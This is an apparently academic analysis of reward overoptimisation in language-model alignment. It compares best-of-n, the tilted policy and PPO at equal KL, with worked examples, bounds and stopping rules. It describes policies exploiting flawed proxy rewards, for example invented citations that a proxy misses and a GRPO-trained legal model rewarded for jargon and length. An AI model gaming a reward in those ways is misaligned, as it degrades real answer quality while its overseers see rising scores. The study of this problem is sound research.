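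Comparing best-of-8 with the tilted policy at the same 1.20 nats makes the reason clearer. Suppose the reference answers' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The tilted policy's mean score is 0.8897 and best-of-8's is 0.8889. The tilted policy returns more of the very highest-scoring answers than best-of-8 does, but also more of the lowest. It returns an answer from the worst tenth about once in 5,800 prompts, while best-of-8 does so once in 100 million, because all eight draws would have to be that bad.

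In this case, the tilted policy's lead carries over if g gets steeper as the score rises, because its extra top answers count for more than its extra bad ones. If g flattens at high scores, the ranking can reverse, as it does very narrowly when g is the square root of the score.

### Errors among the highest-scoring answers

If g turns down at high scores, even stochastic dominance no longer guarantees a higher gold reward, because returning high-scoring answers more often can lower it. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) describes a simple way this could happen. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The training data compares the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third answer has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, fitting the data as closely as possible pushes its score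 above the first answer's without limit, and strong optimisation then selects the third answer, which has a true reward of 0.

Khalaf and colleagues claim that the expected gold reward of best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows, for any bounded gold reward. They distinguish steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise, depending on whether g slopes up or down at the lowest and highest scores. The claim is too strong. Let u again be the fraction of reference answers that score lower, and take $g(u) = u - 0.5u^{10} + 0.2u^{100}$, which is bounded and slopes upwards at both ends. Since the average of $u^k$ under best-of-n is n/(n+k), the gold reward is

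$$\frac{n}{n+1} - 0.5\,\frac{n}{n+10} + 0.2\,\frac{n}{n+100}.$$

This rises to 0.682 at n = 7, falls to 0.630 at around n = 57, and then climbs towards 0.7. The four shapes are still a reasonable guide when g has at most one turning point, but a more irregular g can produce a more irregular gold curve.

How much an error matters depends on where in the score range it occurs. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for the tilted policy, assuming that the reference answers' gold rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that the proxy assigns these same values to the answers in a different order. The proxy scores then have the same distribution whatever the errors, so the KL depends only on β. At a given β, any change in the gold reward comes from the errors alone.

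One set of proxies reversed the order of the best answers, and another reversed the order of the worst. With the first set, the gold reward looked acceptable at small KL but collapsed at large KL. When a proxy ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly, the gold reward still came close to the best possible at moderate KL.

In their formula, the tilted policy weights an answer with score u by $e^{u/\beta}$, so reversing the top tenth lowers the gold reward $e^{0.9/\beta}$ times as much as reversing the bottom tenth. At β = 0.1, which corresponds to about 1.3 nats, the ratio is roughly 8,100. Reversing the top tenth then lowers the gold reward by about 0.01, and reversing the bottom tenth lowers it by about a millionth. If the proxy reverses the entire top half, the gold reward eventually falls back to 0.5, the average of the reference policy.

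The analysis assumes that the proxy score determines the gold reward exactly. Real proxies give some good and bad answers the same score, which makes the effect less sharp, but it still occurs at the highest proxy scores.

Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 answers to a single prompt to simulate a gold reward that equals the proxy reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where it falls as the proxy reward rises. They compared best-of-n with a softer version, which also draws n answers but picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. For the same n, ordinary best-of-n always has the higher expected proxy reward. But with only the top 5% of answers affected, a well-tuned soft version had an expected gold reward about 10% higher from around n = 50. The ranking therefore reversed at equal n, though not at equal KL, and tuning the soft version required gold scores.

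### Answers with equal proxy scores

PPO, DPO and other training methods don't have to preserve the relative frequencies of answers with the same score. An update that makes one high-scoring answer more likely changes weights that the model uses for every answer, so it also changes the probability of answers that resemble it in ways the proxy ignores. For a trained policy, the gold reward has a second term:

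$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{gold}] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[g(s)] + \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{gold} - g(s)].$$

The second term is how much better or worse the policy's answers are, on average, than reference answers with the same score. It is always zero for best-of-n and the tilted policy. For a trained policy it can be positive or negative, and we cannot determine it from any amount of proxy data.

Suppose that at every proxy score, half of the reference policy's answers contain an invented citation that the proxy does not detect, and that an invented citation lowers the gold reward by 1. Now take two policies that otherwise match the reference, one that always invents citations and one that never does. Both have the same proxy reward as the reference and a KL of log 2, or about 0.69 nats, but the first has a gold reward 0.5 lower than the reference and the second has one 0.5 higher.

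Two trained policies can therefore tie on both proxy reward and KL while their gold rewards differ by 1. If the policy with the lower gold reward had a slightly higher proxy reward, ranking by proxy reward would put the two in the wrong order, even if g were a straight line.

Gao and colleagues found different gold rewards for PPO and best-of-n at equal proxy reward. Shifts among equally scored answers could explain this. A curved g could too, because two methods with the same mean score can have different score distributions. Gao and colleagues didn't separate these explanations.

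### A margin test for one pair of policies

A guarantee that also covers trained policies has to work without g. One option is to limit how much the proxy's error can vary. Define the error of an answer as its proxy score minus its gold reward, and suppose that for each prompt all errors lie within an interval of width M. A constant error is harmless, so only the width matters. A's gold lead is its proxy lead minus the difference between the two policies' average errors:

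$$\text{gold lead} = \text{proxy lead} - \big(\mathbb{E}_A[\text{error}] - \mathbb{E}_B[\text{error}]\big).$$

The total variation distance between A and B, written TV(A, B), is the share of probability that one policy would have to move to become the other. It is 0 for identical policies and 1 for policies with no answers in common. On the share 1 − TV where the policies agree, their errors cancel. On the rest, their average errors can differ by at most M. This gives

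$$\text{gold lead} \ge \text{proxy lead} - M\cdot \mathrm{TV}(A,B),$$

so A is certain to lead on the gold reward whenever its proxy lead exceeds M · TV(A, B). If the policies differ on a tenth of their probability and M is 0.5, any proxy lead above 0.05 is safe. For curves that average over prompts, the test uses the average of TV.

M depends on the units of the rewards. Rescaling the proxy leaves its rankings unchanged, so a developer can try different multiples and use the one that makes the test easiest to pass.

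For the tilted policy, the test needs no separate measurement of TV. At equal KL, its proxy lead L over another policy B equals β · KL(B‖A), where A is the tilted policy. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, states that TV is at most the square root of half the KL between two policies. TV is therefore at most $\sqrt{L/(2\beta)}$, and the gold lead is certain if

$$L > \frac{M^2}{2\beta}.$$

The required lead grows as β falls, so stronger optimisation makes the test harder to pass.

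In practice, proxy leads are often far too small to guarantee a gold lead. In the comparison of best-of-8 with the tilted policy, TV is about 0.039 and the proxy lead is about 0.0008. The test guarantees a gold lead only if M is below 0.02, on a proxy that runs from 0 to 1. Few reward models are likely to be that accurate on every answer. A lead that fails the test may still carry over, because the test allows for the worst possible arrangement of errors.

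M is also hard to measure because it covers every answer that either policy might give, including answers unlike any in the validation data. Best-of-n and the tilted policy only reweight the reference policy's answers, so a large sample from the reference gives some idea of M, although the highest-scoring answers are rare in it. But a trained policy may write answers that hardly ever appear in such a sample.

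*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a related bound for a single policy. It compares how much the proxy overestimates the policy with how much it overestimates the reference policy, and shows that these two amounts differ by at most

$$M\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{2}}.$$

The proof limits the change in average error to M times the total variation distance from the reference, and then applies Pinsker's inequality.

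For two methods at the same KL, adding their distances from the reference turns this into a test that requires a proxy lead of more than $M\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Above half a nat, this threshold exceeds $M$. Average errors can never differ by more than $M$, so the formula is useful only below half a nat. That range includes best-of-3, at about 0.43 nats, but not best-of-4, at about 0.64.

The policy further from the reference does not always exploit the proxy more, though the bound might suggest that it does. The same paper gives a counterexample with three answers, each equally likely under the reference policy. All three have a gold reward of 0, but the second has a proxy reward of 1.

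| Policy | Probabilities of the three answers | KL from reference | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | 0 |
| Further policy | 0.700, 0.150, 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 | 0 |
| Nearer policy | 0.333, 0.400, 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 | 0 |

The further policy is about 20 times as far from the reference in KL, but it moves away from the answer that the proxy overrates. The nearer policy moves towards that answer, and the proxy overestimates the policy's average reward by 0.4 instead of 0.15. Both policies satisfy the bound, because KL limits how much the average error can change but not whether it grows or shrinks.

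## A five-answer example in which the ranking reverses at equal KL

At equal KL, the tilted policy always has a higher proxy reward than best-of-n, but best-of-n still scores higher under some gold rewards that rise with the proxy. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example with one prompt and five answers, few enough that we can calculate both policies exactly and see which answers cause the reversal.

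| Answer | Reference probability | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The proxy's scores for a, b and c are nearly right, but it seriously overrates d and e, placing both above c, the best answer. The reference policy rarely gives d or e, and its average gold reward is 0.309.

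The paper runs best-of-n up to n = 4,096 and the tilted policy up to a tilt strength (1/β) of 20. Higher tilt strength means stronger optimisation. Best-of-n has the higher peak gold reward, 0.680 against 0.666. At the largest n and tilt strength, the tilted policy has the higher gold reward, 0.398 against 0.100, but its KL from the reference is 2.66 nats, compared with 5.30 for best-of-n. The paper does not compare the two methods at equal KL, although its setup has everything needed to do so.

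### Best-of-8 and the tilted policy at 1.11 nats

For best-of-n, put the answers in order of proxy score and let $F_i$ be the reference probability of drawing answer i or a lower-scoring one. These values are 0.5, 0.8, 0.96, 0.995 and 1. The winner scores no higher than answer i only if all n draws do, which happens with probability $F_i^n$. The probability that best-of-n returns answer i is therefore

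$$q_n(i) = F_i^n - F_{i-1}^n, \qquad F_0 = 0.$$

For c at n = 8, this probability is 0.96⁸ − 0.8⁸, or 0.554. Calculating the other answers' probabilities the same way and averaging the log-ratio to the reference gives a KL of 1.110 nats.

The tilted policy's KL rises steadily with the tilt strength and equals 1.110 nats at a strength of 5.77.

The comparison has to use the true KL of best-of-8, not the usual upper bound of 1.204 nats. At the upper bound, the tilted policy has a proxy reward of 0.794 instead of 0.778, which would make its lead over best-of-8 look about eight times as large as it is.

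The last two columns below show how much each answer raises or lowers the average reward when we switch from best-of-8 to the tilted policy.

| Answer | Best-of-8 | Tilted policy | Effect on proxy reward | Effect on gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.0039 | 0.0170 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.1639 | 0.1370 | −0.0121 | −0.0134 |
| c | 0.5536 | 0.5507 | −0.0024 | −0.0027 |
| d | 0.2393 | 0.2407 | +0.0013 | +0.0006 |
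| e | 0.0393 | 0.0546 | +0.0153 | +0.0015 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | +0.0021 | −0.0140 |

Best-of-8 has a proxy reward of 0.776 and a gold reward of 0.680. The tilted policy has a higher proxy reward, 0.778, but a lower gold reward, 0.666.

The tilted policy returns both the lowest-scoring answer, a, and the highest-scoring answer, e, more often than best-of-8 does. Best-of-8 returns a only when all eight draws are a, which happens about once in 256 prompts, while the tilted policy returns it about once in 59. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was, so best-of-8 can raise e from 0.5% to at most 4%. The tilted policy has no such cap and makes e almost 11 times as likely. The extra probability it gives a and e comes mostly from returning b less often than best-of-8 does.

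This exchange raises the proxy reward, because the additional e answers contribute slightly more to it than the lost b and c answers did. But e has a gold reward of only 0.1, so the additional e answers contribute far less gold reward than the answers they replace.

Best-of-8 beats the tilted policy even if a developer uses gold scores to choose the best tilt strength. The tilted policy's gold reward peaks near a KL of 1.16 nats, where it is still 0.666.

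### The same comparison at other values of n

Best-of-n trails on the proxy and leads on the gold reward at lighter and heavier optimisation too.

| n | KL (nats) | Tilt strength | Proxy, best-of-n | Proxy, tilted | Gold, best-of-n | Gold, tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.141 | 1.6 | 0.474 | 0.479 | 0.477 | 0.472 |
| 4 | 0.565 | 3.4 | 0.648 | 0.655 | 0.624 | 0.610 |
| 8 | 1.110 | 5.8 | 0.776 | 0.778 | 0.680 | 0.666 |
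| 32 | 2.271 | 16.1 | 0.899 | 0.901 | 0.491 | 0.482 |

At n = 2 and n = 4, both gold rewards are still rising. By n = 32, both have fallen far, and the order is the same.

The proxy leads are small, at most 0.007. Best-of-n is known to be close to the best possible policy on a related measure, the win rate against the reference. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) found that best-of-n's win rate is less than one percentage point below the highest possible at the same KL, assuming that each individual answer has a low probability. The gap was largest at n = 2.

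Two policies can nearly tie on the proxy and still give very different answers. Beirami and colleagues work through a model with three answers, which the reference policy gives with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Best-of-n and the policy with the highest win rate can distribute probability among these answers very differently, yet their curves of win rate against KL almost coincide. When two policies score almost the same on the proxy, a modest proxy error can determine which one scores higher on the gold reward.

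The tilted policy's small lead on the proxy also depends on comparing mean scores. If we instead count how often each policy's answer outscores a reference answer on the proxy, with ties as half a win, best-of-8 wins 86.78% of the time and the tilted policy 86.76%. Best-of-8 then leads on both rewards, so the ranking does not reverse. Gui and colleagues prefer win rate because preference judgments, as they model them, show only which answer is better. Rescaling the rewards without changing the order of the answers fits those judgments equally well, but can change which policy has the higher mean.

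### A reversal without overoptimisation

Overoptimisation could explain the reversal, since the answer with the highest proxy score is nearly worthless. To test this, we can change the gold rewards of the five answers to 0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 and keep everything else the same. The gold reward then never falls as the proxy score rises, so stronger optimisation can't lower either method's gold reward.

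The order still reverses. Best-of-8 has a gold reward of 0.847, and the tilted policy has 0.844. Best-of-n also leads at n = 2 (0.558 to 0.556) and n = 4 (0.740 to 0.734). At n = 32 it leads by only 0.0004, because both policies almost always return an answer with a gold reward of 0.9.

The ranking reverses because neither policy's scores stochastically dominate the other's. Best-of-8 returns an answer that scores above answer a 99.6% of the time, against 98.3% for the tilted policy. The tilted policy more often returns c or something that scores higher, 84.6% of the time against 83.2%. Under the new gold rewards, b scores 0.6 more than a, and c scores 0.3 more than b. The tilted policy therefore loses about 0.0079 by returning answer a more often and gains only about 0.0041 by reaching c more often. On the proxy, the step from a to b is smaller (0.45), the step from b to c is larger (0.35),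 and the tilted policy also gains from the further steps to d and e, which it reaches more often.

The example does not depend on the three top gold rewards being equal. If d has a gold reward of 0.901 and e has 0.902, the gold reward rises at every step and best-of-8 still leads.

Even a much better proxy can produce a reversal. Suppose the proxy is exactly right about four answers and underrates only b, whose gold reward is x, so that the five gold rewards are 0, x, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00. Best-of-8 earns the higher gold reward once x exceeds about 0.529. The proxy gives b a score of 0.45, so an error of 0.08 on one mediocre answer is enough to reverse the methods' order, even though the proxy ranks all five answers correctly.

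### Applying the margin test

A developer who has only the proxy scores and a bound on the proxy's errors could try the margin test, which requires a proxy lead greater than the error width times the total variation distance. With the original gold rewards, the error (proxy minus gold) ranges from −0.10 for c to +0.90 for e, so the width is 1.0. The total variation distance is 0.030, the total probability the tilted policy adds to a, d and e. The tilted policy needs a proxy lead above 0.030 but leads by 0.002, so it fails the test.

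The test correctly gives no guarantee, since the gold ranking reverses. It allows for a gold deficit of up to 0.028, twice the actual deficit of 0.014. The version that needs only the proxy lead and the tilt strength is useless here, because it requires a lead of 2.9 on a proxy that runs from 0 to 1.

With the gold rewards that never fall, the errors span only 0.25, but the test still requires a lead of 0.0075. The errors would have to span less than about 0.071 to guarantee the tilted policy's lead at n = 8. This limit is strict but not overcautious, because when the proxy errs only on b, the ranking reverses once that error exceeds 0.079.

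### How far five answers can be trusted

The example proves that a reversal at equal KL is possible, but it doesn't show how often one happens in language models or how large it usually is. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes the same limitation of its own setup, which leaves out learned reward models and long, composed answers. With some other choices of probabilities and rewards, the tilted policy would be ahead on both the proxy and gold rewards. A real comparison also averages over many prompts, so a larger lead on some prompts may outweigh a reversal on others.

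Best-of-n and the tilted policy may also be more alike in practice than they are here. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) cites a proof that best-of-n approaches the tilted policy in the limit under simplifying assumptions, but notes that the two need not be close in finite cases. This example is very far from that limit, since it has only five answers and the reference policy gives one of them half the time.

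At n = 8, the gold gap of 0.014 is about 4% of best-of-8's gain over the reference. Using sampled answers alone, it would take about 2,900 from each policy for this gap to reach two standard errors, and more than 50,000 from each for the proxy lead to do so. A typical evaluation with a couple of thousand prompts would probably show a tie on the proxy and might or might not detect the gold gap.

Aouad and colleagues applied both methods to the same answers, so their data could show how common such reversals are. But their published fits concern the peak gold reward, not how the methods rank at equal KL. They plotted the gold scores for four of the prompts, and in all four the scores had a longer tail on the low side. A few very bad answers below a large group of decent ones would favour best-of-n, which avoids the lowest-scoring answers more reliably than the tilted policy does. But if the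 proxy scores have the same long tail, the gold reward may still rise almost linearly with the proxy, and the tilted policy would then keep its lead.

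## How rankings change as optimisation deepens

In the five-answer example, best-of-n had the higher gold reward at every KL compared. In other cases the gold curves cross, so one method is better under light optimisation and the other under heavy optimisation. This can happen even if the proxy curves never cross. We can calculate where the gold curves cross using the formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted to theirs.

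### Two formulas for the gold curve

Both formulas use the distance d, which is the square root of KL. The gain in gold reward over the reference policy is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \ \text{ for best-of-n}, \qquad R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d) \ \text{ for PPO}.$$

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. A larger α makes the gold reward rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. The values for best-of-n and PPO are not comparable, because β multiplies d² in one formula and d log d in the other.

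The proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, and Gao and colleagues interpret the gap between its slope and α as the reward lost to random error in the proxy. They attribute β mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. In their fits, β fell smoothly as the proxy model got larger, which they interpret as a sign that larger proxies are more robust. For PPO, a single α fitted every proxy size, and only β changed.

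Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β − β log d for PPO.

| | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| KL at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta^2)$ | $e^{2\alpha/\beta-2}$ |
| Gold gain at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| KL at which the gain is back to zero | $\alpha^2/\beta^2$ | $e^{2\alpha/\beta}$ |

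Under these formulas, best-of-n loses its whole gain by four times the KL of its peak, and PPO by about 7.4 times. (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the gold reward well for up to 60,000. They warn that the PPO formula probably fails at small KL, because its slope is infinite at d = 0, which is impossible for a bounded reward. Alternatives with a finite slope either predicted the gold reward less well at high KL or needed an extra constant. Neither the best-of-n nor the PPO formula fits the proxy reward well, so the proxy curve is harder to extrapolate than the gold curve.

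### Where two gold curves cross

Two curves of the best-of-n form meet where α₁ − β₁d = α₂ − β₂d, which gives

$$d = \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_2}{\beta_1-\beta_2}.$$

This distance is positive only if the method with the larger α also has the larger β, so that it gains faster at first but starts to fall sooner. A method with a larger α and a smaller β leads at every KL.

For two PPO curves, the same ratio gives log d at the crossing instead of d. The PPO fits use one α for all proxy sizes, so the ratio is zero and the fitted curves all cross at d = 1, a KL of 1 nat. Below 1 nat, the formula ranks the smallest proxies highest because they have the largest β. This is more likely a fault of the formula near zero KL than a real advantage of small proxies.

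If we extend a best-of-n curve and a PPO curve far enough, PPO always ends up ahead on the gold reward, because the d² penalty for best-of-n outgrows the d log d penalty for PPO. But best-of-n may never get that far in practice, since reaching a KL divergence of 20 nats takes more than a billion draws.

Suppose methods A and B optimise the same proxy and both have gold curves of the best-of-n form. At least one of them must be a variant of best-of-n, because ordinary best-of-n has only one curve for a given proxy and reference policy. A has α = 1.0 and β = 0.25, and B has α = 0.8 and β = 0.15. The proxy reward is 1.2d for A and 1.0d for B. These values are invented but possible. If the proxy scores are normally distributed with variance 1, the tilted policy reaches about 1.41d, which is more than either method.

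| KL | d | Proxy, A | Proxy, B | Gold, A | Gold, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.80 | 1.50 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.40 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7.1 | 2.67 | 3.20 | 2.67 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| 9 | 3 | 3.60 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 1.05 |

The gold curves cross at d = 0.2/0.1 = 2, or a KL of 4 nats. A leads up to that point, where its gold reward peaks at 1.00. B leads at every KL above 4 nats, although A has the higher proxy reward over the whole range. B's gold reward peaks at about 1.07, near 7.1 nats.

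A's proxy lead triples between 1 and 9 nats, while its gold lead of 0.10 becomes a deficit of 0.30. A growing proxy lead therefore doesn't show that the gold ranking will hold. The proxy curves also don't show whether the gold curves cross. They would be just as plausible if A's β were 0.14 instead of 0.25, in which case A would lead on the gold reward at every KL.

Real gold curves can diverge in a similar way. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rises and then falls as n grows, while a more cautious variant keeps improving.

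A method may also never reach the KL at which a crossing occurs. Ordinary best-of-n needs about 147 draws to reach 4 nats and about 3,300 to reach 7.1. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) points out that tied scores can limit it further. When n is very large, best-of-n chooses evenly among the answers that share the top proxy score. If 100 of 1,000 equally likely answers share it, the KL can't exceed log 10, about 2.3 nats, so best-of-n can't reach a crossing at 4 nats.

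### Stopping rules

Whether a developer should prefer A or B depends on where each method stops. The three rules below give different results for the same pair of curves.

| Stopping rule | A stops at | B stops at | Gold, A | Gold, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 2.25 nats | 2.25 nats | 2.25 nats | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Highest gold reward | 4 nats | 7.1 nats | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Stop when another nat adds less than 0.2 to the proxy reward | 9 nats | 6.25 nats | 0.75 | 1.06 |

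Stopping at the highest gold reward requires gold scores. The last rule requires only proxy scores, but it stops A well past the crossing and A's peak. A's proxy reward rises faster, so A runs longer under this rule. At the end, A has a higher proxy reward than B (3.6 against 2.5) but a clearly lower gold reward.

A KL penalty doesn't prevent overoptimisation. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty in PPO, the gold reward depended only on the KL the policy had reached, so a stronger penalty worked like stopping earlier. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

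A better stopping rule needs some measure of quality other than the proxy. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes a rule that halts a run based on its scores on separate evaluations, intended for platforms that train many models at once. In a simulated mix of healthy and overoptimised runs, 98% of the rule's detections were correct, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of the healthy runs. It did better than two simpler rules, one that stopped every run at a fixed point in training and one that waited for the loss to level off. Nobody has yet validated *EvalStop* on real training runs, and its usefulness would depend on how well the evaluations track the gold reward.

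For best-of-n, as *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out, gold scores for one pool of answers are enough to estimate the gold reward at every n up to the pool's size. Sort N answers to a prompt by proxy score, from lowest to highest. If there are no ties, the answer in position i wins among n answers drawn at random from the pool with probability

$$\binom{i-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected gold reward at that n. This shortcut doesn't work for PPO, because each checkpoint generates new answers that need their own gold scores.

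### Tuning the strength of selection

Khalaf and colleagues use such a pool to choose how strongly to optimise. Their procedure, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both proxy and gold scores, and they suggest getting the gold scores from a stronger but more expensive judge. It replaces each proxy score with its rank u, a fraction between 0 and 1, and then looks for the n at which the gold reward stops changing. With g(u) for the average gold reward at rank u, that n satisfies

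$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0.$$

In the toy example, g(u) is proportional to $u^{12}(1-u)$, scaled so that its maximum is 1. The best answers rank around 0.92, and those at the very top are worthless. The equation puts the optimal n at √156, about 12.5, and best-of-12 and best-of-13 tie for the highest gold reward, 0.68. A single draw gets 0.19, and best-of-100 gets 0.27.

HedgeTune relies on the claim that the gold reward has at most one turning point as n grows, but an earlier counterexample showed that this isn't always true. In that counterexample, HedgeTune could select n = 7, where the gold reward is 0.682, although n = 1,000 gives 0.686. Its equation also holds at the bottom of a dip. Calculating the whole curve from the pool and taking its maximum avoids both problems.

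Khalaf and colleagues also tested trained proxies. They took the answers that Coste and colleagues had generated, 12,600 for each of 800 prompts, and scored them with reward models of 44 million parameters. These proxies had learned from between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, either clean or with 25% of the labels flipped. The gold curves took several shapes:

- Some rose and then fell. This was more pronounced with flipped labels and more apparent with less training data.
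- Some fell from the start, so the best choice was n = 1, which means no optimisation at all.
- A few fell or stayed flat at low and moderate n and then rose, a pattern the paper calls reward grokking.

If the gold reward under best-of-n first falls and then rises, a developer who saw only the first part of the curve would rank best-of-n below the reference policy and might never discover the later improvement.

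In the same experiment, the softer version of best-of-n, with its randomness tuned on gold scores, matched the peak gold reward of ordinary best-of-n and then stayed almost level as n grew. But ordinary best-of-n reaches the same peak if the developer uses those gold scores to choose n.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad and colleagues relate the useful amount of optimisation to M, the number of comparisons behind the proxy. In their theoretical model, the gold rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A policy that uses M comparisons and moves at most K nats from the reference can then gain no more than

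$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The formula combines two separate limits, one from KL and one from the data. Moving K nats can raise the average of a normally distributed reward by at most σ√(2K), even if the rewards are known exactly. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the comparisons give no information about the rest. At best, the policy picks the answer with the highest reward among those 2pM, and the highest of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most σ√(2 log N).

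Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy whose gain grows at the same rate, up to a constant factor. They recommend that the KL limit grow in line with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only about 2.3 nats.

The limit depends on both the number of comparisons and p, the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. For the 90,000 training comparisons that Gao and colleagues used, the two limits meet at 12.1 nats if every answer is relevant to every prompt, but at 5.2 nats if only one in a thousand is. In the model, p is a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts, and nobody can measure it directly from a real dataset.

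Past the point where the limits meet, extra proxy reward can't raise the ceiling on the gold gain. Comparisons of proxy rewards are least reliable there, but the theorem doesn't show that the gold reward falls. In the construction, each answer's proxy score is its expected gold reward given the comparisons. Every policy's proxy and gold rewards are therefore equal on average over the random data, and a proxy lead carries over at any depth of optimisation. An ordinary reward model lacks this property, so its gold curve may start to fall, and two gold curves may cross, well before the limit.

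Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gold reward depends on M. For each trained proxy, they used gold scores to find the best n or the best tilt, then fitted a constant plus a multiple of √log M to the peak gains. The table gives R², the share of the variation that the fit explains. To make the noisy labels, they drew each preference at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the labels in the largest dataset.

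| Proxy | Labels | R², best-of-n | R², tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Noiseless | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7B | Noiseless | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4B | Noiseless | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The same form fits both methods, but their peaks can differ in height because each fit has its own constants. For the 0.6B proxy with noiseless labels, growth in proportion to √M fits much worse, with an R² of 0.803 for best-of-n. Growth in proportion to log M fits almost as well as √log M (0.990), and the paper's statistical test can't separate the two. The test does favour √log M for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

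The number of training prompts grew with the number of comparisons, from 2 prompts in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so part of the improvement may come from more varied prompts. The fits also don't show whether the KL at the peak grows with log M, which a developer would need to know to set a limit.

Collecting comparisons in rounds may extend the useful range much faster. Gao and colleagues consider training a fresh reward model k times during PPO, each time on new judgments. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gain becomes

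$$R(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

The peak then occurs at k times the original d and is k times as high, so two rounds would quadruple the KL at the peak. This result was calculated rather than tested experimentally, and they expect it to fail once k is large enough.

### A fall in accuracy early in training

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, describe a proxy that was harmful almost from the start. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 16 sets of yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy was a hand-written score that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, whether or not the answer was right. They measured accuracy on 84 held-out questions at three checkpoints, all in the first tenth of training.

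| Training step | Logged KL | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

The number of correct answers fell from 42 to 28 in a single training run, so chance could account for part of the drop. The drop also may not mean that the model became worse at law. The prompt asked for the verdict on the last line, and the software cut answers off at 256 tokens. The proxy rewarded longer answers, so more of them were cut off before the verdict. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, the share of answers with a verdict had fallen from 90.0% to 10.9%, and accuracy had fallen to 7.2%.

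The KL values look far too small for the measured 17-point drop in accuracy between the first and last of these checkpoints. If they were the KL of whole answers, Pinsker's inequality would limit the expected change to about 8 percentage points. Sahoo and Shenk don't say whether the logged value is per answer or per token. If it is a per-token average, the KL of a whole answer at step 45 would be roughly 1 to 2 nats, which is within the range of best-of-8 and best-of-12.

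There is evidence against using a single KL limit for every task, even one as low as 1 to 2 nats. In Khalaf and colleagues' toy example, the gold reward is still rising at 1.2 nats, but for some of their trained proxies any optimisation was harmful. A limit can transfer between similar settings. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL when they optimised the same proxy. But a developer who changes the proxy or the task needs new gold scores to find the new peak.

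## Experiments comparing optimisers on the same reward model

In some comparisons of optimisers, the methods share preference data but not a reward model, and many papers report only the gold reward instead of both rewards at each KL. Gold results alone show which method is better, but not whether a developer who could see only the proxy reward would have chosen it.

### The KL penalty in PPO

In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against a proxy reward model of the same size, varied the KL penalty between runs, and plotted both rewards against KL. At a given KL, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward but no measurable difference in gold reward. A developer who compared only the proxy curves would have picked the penalised version without gaining any gold reward at the same KL.

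The lead in proxy reward therefore brought no gain in gold reward and only widened the gap between the two. Because of this wider gap, Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in all their other PPO experiments.

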